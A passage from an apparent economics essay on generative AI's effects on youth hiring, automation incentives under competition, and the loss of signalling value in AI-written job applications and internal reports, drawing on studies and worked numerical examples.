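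They don't claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for the education an occupation requires, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But it widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked, so higher borrowing costs probably don't explain all of it.

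The French evidence is similar. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

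Hiring can fall without any jobs disappearing. If 15 people leave a firm of 100 each year, it has to hire 15 to stay the same size. If only 10 leave, it hires 10 and still has 100 employees, but five young people who would have got a job there have to look elsewhere.

Genre and Parpais report on another French survey that bears on the premise that rivals force prices down. The roughly 7,000 firms that responded in early 2026 expected higher productivity and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, but no significant fall in their selling prices. They may expect small savings, or they may not expect competitors to make them pass the savings on to customers. In the second case, competition will put little pressure on them to cut their remaining waste. DG Trésor, the French treasury, notes that the first redundancies attributable to AI were mainly in finance and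 IT, but that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment.

Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. The Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations had risen since 2019, mainly because unemployed people found it harder to get hired. Workers in these occupations continued to lose or leave jobs at about the same rate as those in less exposed ones. Part of the rise in unemployment risk may predate ChatGPT, and a weak economy also reduces hiring. CSLS's *The Weakest Link*, a report on young Canadians' job prospects, concludes that the slowing economy is clearly part of the explanation.

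Most of the change in these findings has been in the hiring of beginners, which doesn't look like competition removing pointless jobs. If competition were doing that, firms would be cutting existing posts whose work nobody needs. When a firm shrinks by not replacing people who leave, it loses whichever posts fall vacant, regardless of what they contribute.

### What job cuts and surviving jobs prove

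In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026, *The AI Layoff Trap*). This doesn't show that half the jobs had been worthless, because a job can also disappear when its output becomes cheap to produce. Telephone companies once employed large numbers of operators to connect calls by hand, then replaced them with automatic exchanges even though the calls were as useful as ever.

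A company might also have hired too many people, or need to cut costs for reasons unrelated to AI, and cite AI because it is a more flattering explanation. Or it might be cutting work it will later miss. An outsider would have to see what happened to the work to tell these cases apart. If software now does the same fraud checks, the company still wants them. If nobody writes the weekly planning report any more and nobody has asked for it, the report was probably worthless. If customers wait longer for help and the company starts hiring again, the work was worth doing.

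A job's survival is weak evidence of its value. The employer may be in a protected market, a rule may require the job, or the job may exist only to match a rival's efforts. A firm's long life is also weak evidence that it is well run. In an example Alchian borrowed from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing through luck alone.

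Comparing many similar firms would give better evidence. If firms that employ internal auditors regularly outlast otherwise similar firms that don't, the auditors are probably worth employing for those firms, but this wouldn't show that they benefit society as a whole.

### Competition that automates too much

The market selection argument also assumes that firms are better off without the jobs that competition removes. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas built a model in which competition removes too many jobs, even from the point of view of the firms that cut them. Workers are also customers, and a firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving but loses only a small part of the spending that the worker gives up, while its rivals lose the rest.

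In a worked example, seven identical firms each have 200 tasks. A worker costs $100 per task and AI costs $30, so automating a task saves $70. A displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, so they lose $70 per task. Workers spend half their income on this industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales for each automated task. Each firm loses only a seventh of that, or $5.

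Some tasks are harder to hand over to AI than others. The cost of doing so starts near zero and rises by 50 cents with each task, so the 70th costs $35 and the 130th costs $65. Each firm keeps automating until the next task costs $65 to hand over, because its own gain is $70 − $5. If the firms could agree on a limit, they would stop at $35, because their joint gain is $70 − $35. In the model's notation:

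share automated under competition = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) / *k*

share that maximises the firms' joint profit = (*s* − *ℓ*) / *k*

Here *s* is the saving per task ($70), *ℓ* is the industry's lost sales per task ($35), *N* is the number of firms (7) and *k* measures how quickly automation gets harder (100). The shares come to 65% and 35%.

| Per firm | No automation | Firms agree on a limit | Firms compete |
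|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | 0 | 70 | 130 |
| Savings after the cost of handing over tasks | $0 | $3,675 | $4,875 |
| Lost sales | $0 | $2,450 | $4,550 |
| Change in profit | $0 | +$1,225 | +$325 |
| Workers' lost income | $0 | $4,900 | $9,100 |

Competition leaves both the firms and their workers worse off than the limit would. No firm gains by holding back alone, because it would give up its own savings and still lose sales from its rivals' automation. The gap grows with the number of firms. A monopolist bears the whole loss in sales, so it has no reason to automate too much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a tax on each automated task would solve the problem. In this example the tax would be $30, the sales that the other six firms lose when one task is automated.

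The result depends heavily on how much of their lost income displaced workers recover. If they recover all of it, the gap disappears, and if they move to better-paid jobs, competing firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that past waves of displacement caused large, lasting losses of earnings. But the payroll data show no widespread displacement so far, so the loss of spending is probably still small.

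The way the model counts losses is also a problem. Output stays the same however much the firms automate, so when spending falls, customers get the same goods for less money. The model includes the firms' loss but not the customers' gain. In the basic version, money that owners save also leaves the industry, although it could support sales elsewhere in the economy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that some excess automation remains when owners spend part of their profits in the industry, but their benchmark still counts only the firms' profits and the workers' pay.

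Every task in the model produces something that customers buy, so the model does not cover unread reports. But the people who write those reports also spend their wages, so a firm that dismisses them reduces its rivals' sales too. This is a reason to replace their income while they look for other work, for example with wage insurance, but not to keep the reports, since the same payment would support the same spending without the reports.

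## How employers judge people once written output is cheap

Employers often judge applicants by writing they have no other use for, such as cover letters. A cover letter matters because it shows something about the applicant, so a tool that lets anyone write a good one in a minute can improve the text and still destroy its value to employers.

### Why a signal has to cost the able less

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how a difficult or expensive act can reveal something about a person even if it produces nothing. His standard example is education. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, economics podcast hosts Benzell and Fradkin discussed a tribe that admits only people who have killed a lion. The tribe may have no use for the lion, but killing one shows strength because it is easy for the strong and nearly impossible for the weak.

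*Spence's Job Market Signaling Model*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Ferrara, describes some workers who produce 1 and others who produce 2, with the signal costing the second group half as much. The same proportions can be applied, in dollars, to a freelancer's written proposal. Suppose half of all freelancers are able and do work worth $2,000 to a client, while the others do work worth $1,000. Clients can't tell them apart, and competition between clients makes them pay what they expect the work to be worth. Each page of a proposal, which clients throw away after hiring, costs an able freelancer $50 of effort and a less able one $100.

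Clients now pay $2,000 to anyone who sends at least ten pages and $1,000 to everyone else. Writing ten pages costs a less able freelancer $1,000, which equals the extra pay, so they gain nothing by doing it. It costs an able freelancer $500, which leaves a gain of $500. Only able freelancers write proposals, so the clients' rule correctly identifies them. Any minimum between 10 and 20 pages works. Below 10, less able freelancers would write proposals too, and above 20, even able freelancers would stop.

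If a page cost every freelancer $50 to write, no minimum length would separate the able from the less able, because any proposal worth writing for one would be worth writing for all. So the signal has to be expensive, and more expensive for less able freelancers.

In this example the proposals make nobody better off. Without them, clients would pay everyone the average of $1,500. With them, the able get $2,000 but spend $500, so they still end up with $1,500, while the less able get only $1,000. The economist David Autor points out in his teaching notes on Spence that people may have good private reasons to reveal information whose net social value is zero or negative. The information becomes valuable to society when it changes who does what. If some clients need a program that must not fail and others need a simple web page, knowing which freelancers suit which job helps everyone.

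### What happens when writing gets cheaper

AI reduces the cost of a page, and the result depends on whose cost falls most.

| | Cost of a page for the less able | Cost of a page for the able | Shortest proposal that separates them | What it costs the able |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $100 | $50 | 10 pages | $500 |
| AI halves both costs | $50 | $25 | 20 pages | $500 |
| AI cuts the less able's cost more sharply | $20 | $15 | 50 pages | $750 |
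| AI makes the costs equal | $10 | $10 | none | – |
| AI cuts the able's cost more sharply | $50 | $10 | 20 pages | $200 |

The last column is $1,000 times an able person's cost per page, divided by a less able person's, so only the ratio of the two costs matters. If AI halves both costs, proposals get twice as long and able people spend as much as before, much like the two design agencies that both bought the tool. If AI makes the costs equal, proposals no longer show who is more able.

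When AI narrows the gap between less able and more able applicants without closing it, employers can still tell them apart, but standing out becomes harder even though each page is easier to write. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, studies this case in a fuller model, in which companies sell AI help to applicants of two ability levels. AI can leave people worse off overall, although employers still learn exactly who is able, because able applicants have to produce so much more to stand out. A seller can profit from making its tool better for weaker applicants, because able applicants then have to buy more of it.

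Separation also fails when standing out costs able workers more than they gain from being recognized, or when there is a limit on what they can send. Suppose clients refuse to look at more than 20 pages. In the third row of the table, a less able freelancer could fill 20 pages for $400 and earn $1,000 more, so everyone would send 20 pages. A page limit saved the design agencies money, but here it would also keep clients from telling able freelancers from less able ones.

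### Job applications on Freelancer.com

The best evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs by naming a price and writing a brief proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) analysed about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them. They had a language model score each proposal on nine questions, such as whether the writer had understood the task. They gave double weight to questions about tailoring to the job, and set those scores to zero if the freelancer had reused an old proposal almost unchanged.

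Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as a bid $26 lower, when the average bid was about $149. That is a lot for a text that took under a minute and a half on average, including reading the job post. But each job attracted about 29 applications, so a freelancer might have to write dozens to win one. Freelancers who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. This fits Spence's model, with the time spent making the proposal a credible signal.

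By the spring of 2024 the same improvement was worth only $15. Proposals written with the website's own AI tool scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among those written with the tool, the ones that took longer scored lower. A high score no longer predicted a good result. The time a freelancer spent on a proposal still did, about as well as before, but employers can't see that time and can no longer infer it from the text.

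Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without proposals, so freelancers competed only on price and their profiles. Employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able freelancers tended to require higher pay, so they lost work when price mattered more. Their profiles didn't help much, since details such as reputation and country explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

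The financial damage was modest. Wages fell by 5%, and freelancers' total gain from the market fell by 4% even though they no longer spent time writing. Employers gained slightly because they paid less, so the total gain for both sides fell by 1%. These figures describe a market in which employers learn nothing from proposals, but in 2024 employers still paid something for a good one. The figures also rely on the model's estimates of ability, which are based on bids and effort, since nobody measured ability directly.

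*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies the same website around April 2023, when it gave its AI writing tool to members on the more expensive plans. The study covers 5.5 million bids on 106,714 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, and measures tailoring more simply, by the overlap in words between a letter and the job post. Letters became more tailored, and weak writers improved most. Using the tool raised the chance that an employer would reply to an applicant by an estimated 3.6 percentage points, from a base of 7%, but the estimate is imprecise and the advantage faded after two months.

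The link between tailoring and employers' replies fell by 51%, and the link with job offers fell by 79%. GPT-4, which came out a month before the tool, may account for part of these drops. Freelancers had used the tool for only 17% of letters, but employers couldn't tell which, so they had reason to discount them all, and people who had written their own letters lost credit too.

Most applicants sent the AI's draft almost unchanged. When the same applicant spent longer editing, the chance of an offer rose by about half the average offer rate for each standard deviation of extra time. So employers could still see some kinds of effort, though not from how closely the wording matched the job post.

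Cui and colleagues found no change in the number of jobs that employers filled or freelancers finished. This is consistent with Galdin and Silbert's simulation, which is mainly about who gets the work, because a market can fill the same number of jobs with worse-matched people.

### When AI hides ability and when it reveals it

Freelancers' proposals are short, and most freelancers live far from the client. *Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (accepted by the Journal of Labor Economics in February 2026), tested cover letters for ordinary graduate jobs. The researchers gave 137 students at two Dutch universities an hour to write to one of four large firms, including Philips and PwC, and chose at random who could use ChatGPT. Recruiters from those firms graded the letters without knowing about the experiment.

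Letters written with ChatGPT scored 0.22 standard deviations higher, a marginally significant difference, and the weakest letters gained most. But the recruiters were no more inclined to interview the students who wrote them. ChatGPT improved the openings and closings, but the recruiters cared most about clarity and why the applicant wanted the job. Grammatical errors fell by 39%, but the words got longer and the text became harder to read. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on interviews. The free version of ChatGPT at the time was also far weaker than current models, which may explain an applicant's motivation more convincingly.

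In a second experiment, 401 recruiters judged some of the same letters and could not tell better than chance which ones involved AI. When the researchers told them, they liked the best letters written without AI more and were more likely to invite those applicants to an interview. So strong writers can lose out when recruiters don't know who used AI. Abbas Nejad and colleagues estimate that worse matches between people and jobs cause a loss of up to 0.8%, about as small as Galdin and Silbert's figure.

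AI can also make ability easier to see. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) show in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that this depends on whether AI improves experts' writing more than other people's. Suppose an expert's pitch would score 7 on average and a novice's 5, with some luck in each score. If AI adds 1 point to the expert's score and 3 to the novice's, both average 8 and the employer can't tell them apart by their pitches. If it adds 3 to the expert's and 1 to the novice's, they average 10 and 6. The gap doubles while the luck stays the same, so the employer makes fewer mistakes than without AI.

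In a 2023 experiment, 343 people wrote job applications or business pitches. Each person wrote about a field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing tried to identify which writers were experts, knowing which pitches involved ChatGPT.

On average, ChatGPT helped the novices slightly more, and screening errors rose by 4% to 9%, depending on the measure, though on the simplest measure, the average squared error, the change was too small to detect. The evaluators were willing to pay about 8% more for a background check or market research. But among writers from countries where English is not a main language, ChatGPT helped the experts more, and the evaluators became more accurate. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that people who know a field's vocabulary in English can steer the tool even if their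 general English is poor, while novices can't.

Evaluators had never been able to tell much from the written pitches about who was an expert. Across all pitches, they rated 36% of the real experts and 32% of the non-experts as more than 60% likely to be experts. The loss of accuracy was small partly because accuracy was low to begin with.

Cowgill told Benzell and Fradkin that AI may seem to help weak candidates most because, on many tests, too many people can score near the maximum. A one-page letter can only be so good. A take-home task analysing a large dataset leaves more room for better work, so an expert with AI might do far better than a novice with the same tool. If so, an employer would learn more about candidates by setting harder tasks and allowing AI than by setting easy tasks and forbidding it.

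### What employers can use instead

In an article for Knowledge at Wharton, the economist Judd Kessler points out that a careful application letter used to show employers both that the applicant was good and that the applicant wanted this particular job. Now that anyone can send hundreds of tailored letters, employers need other evidence of both.

Employers could use live tests and interviews. Vaccari's model includes a similar option, a supervised work trial that gives able applicants a bigger advantage than writing does. But testing is expensive. Jobs in Galdin and Silbert's sample attracted about 63 applications each after ChatGPT's release, and the average winning bid was $108. If an employer's time is worth $50 an hour, half an hour with every applicant would cost $1,575, and half an hour with just five would cost $125, more than the average winning bid.

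A paid trial makes more sense for such jobs. *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, a magazine article from Galdin's employer, the Tuck School of Business, reports her suggestion that clients could hire someone for the first 10% of a job and see how it goes. Trying three people on a tenth of a $108 job costs about $32, and the employer gets some usable work. A trial is harder to arrange for a permanent post, because few people will leave one job for a week's trial at another.

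AI could make live screening cheaper. BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI on the Labour Market* reports an experiment in which either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent interviewed 70,000 applicants. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more staying at least 30 days. The 30-day figure suggests the extra hires suited the work. These gains may not last, because applicants can also use AI in remote interviews.

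Employers can also rely more on an applicant's past. On Freelancer.com, the link between a freelancer's review score and employers' replies rose by 5% after the AI tool arrived, although review scores predicted job offers no better than before. The rise was much smaller than the 51% fall for tailored letters, so reputation replaced only part of the information employers used to get from letters. Relying on reputation also favours people who already have one over newcomers, who had little to offer besides a good proposal. Newcomers who had never won a job on the site sent 13% of the applications in Galdin and Silbert's sample before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards.

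References work in a similar way. Kessler and Sara Heller, an economist at the University of Michigan, gave randomly chosen young people a short letter of recommendation from their supervisor at a summer job. The letters raised employment in the following year by 4.5% and earnings over four years by 4.9%. Kessler argues that it doesn't matter if the supervisor used AI to write the letter, because the supervisor still vouches for the person. Some of the gain may have come at the expense of applicants without a letter.

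Kessler also recommends networking, since an hour spent having coffee with one firm's employee can't be spent on another firm. That hour does show interest, but applicants can arrange it much more easily if they live nearby, can afford the trip and know whom to ask. So the change probably helps people who have contacts, a track record or a talent for interviews, and people who do good work but write badly. It hurts strong writers with no experience, and newcomers generally.

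### Proof of work inside the firm

Managers keep judging people after hiring them, and much of the work they see is written. Researchers have studied job applications far more than office reports, so what follows is inferred from Spence's model, without measurements to support it.

Suppose a manager has to promote one of two analysts. The better one writes 12 memos a quarter and the other writes eight, so the count is a fair guide to ability even if hardly anyone needs the memos. With AI, either could write 40, and the number depends mainly on how many each chooses to send. If the manager still goes by the count, the promotion goes to whoever is willing to send the most. Both analysts then have a personal incentive to write more, which leaves their colleagues with more to read. The bank's report writers might have the same incentive when AI frees two-thirds of their time. The count stays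 informative only where better staff get much more out of the tool, which is Cowgill and colleagues' condition.

Long reports have also served as proof that someone thought a matter through. A director might ask for a 40-page report before approving any new project, then read the one-page recommendation and skim the rest. The other 39 pages matter because they take three weeks to write, and an analyst who knows the subject finds them much easier to write than one who doesn't.

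Suppose the director receives ten such reports a year, and nine come from people who have thought carefully. Those nine projects earn the firm $200,000 each, while the tenth is badly planned and loses $300,000. If the director approves all ten, the firm gains 9 × $200,000 − $300,000 = $1.5 million.

Then AI makes it possible to produce the 39 pages in an afternoon. The same nine careful proposals arrive, along with six careless ones that look just as thorough. If the director still trusts long reports, the firm gains 9 × $200,000 − 6 × $300,000 = $0. If the director stops trusting them and approves nothing, the result is the same. (It could be worse, because some of the nine may think less carefully once they no longer have to write everything out.)

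The analysts who wrote the original ten reports have saved about 120 hours each, worth $60,000 in total at $50 an hour. A forecast based on hours and wages would count that as a gain, but the firm has lost $1.5 million, even though nobody ever used the information in the 39 pages.

The director could recover most of this by questioning each author for an hour without notes. If that costs $200 of staff time per proposal and exposes the careless authors, the firm spends $3,000, keeps the nine good projects and still saves the writing time. The long report's value as proof therefore depends on how much the next best proof costs, and here a conversation is cheap. Proof costs more when the director doesn't know enough to ask good questions, or when it has to satisfy a court or a regulator years later. But a director who doesn't realise that length no longer proves anything won't ask the questions,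 and until that changes, automating pages with worthless content loses the firm money.
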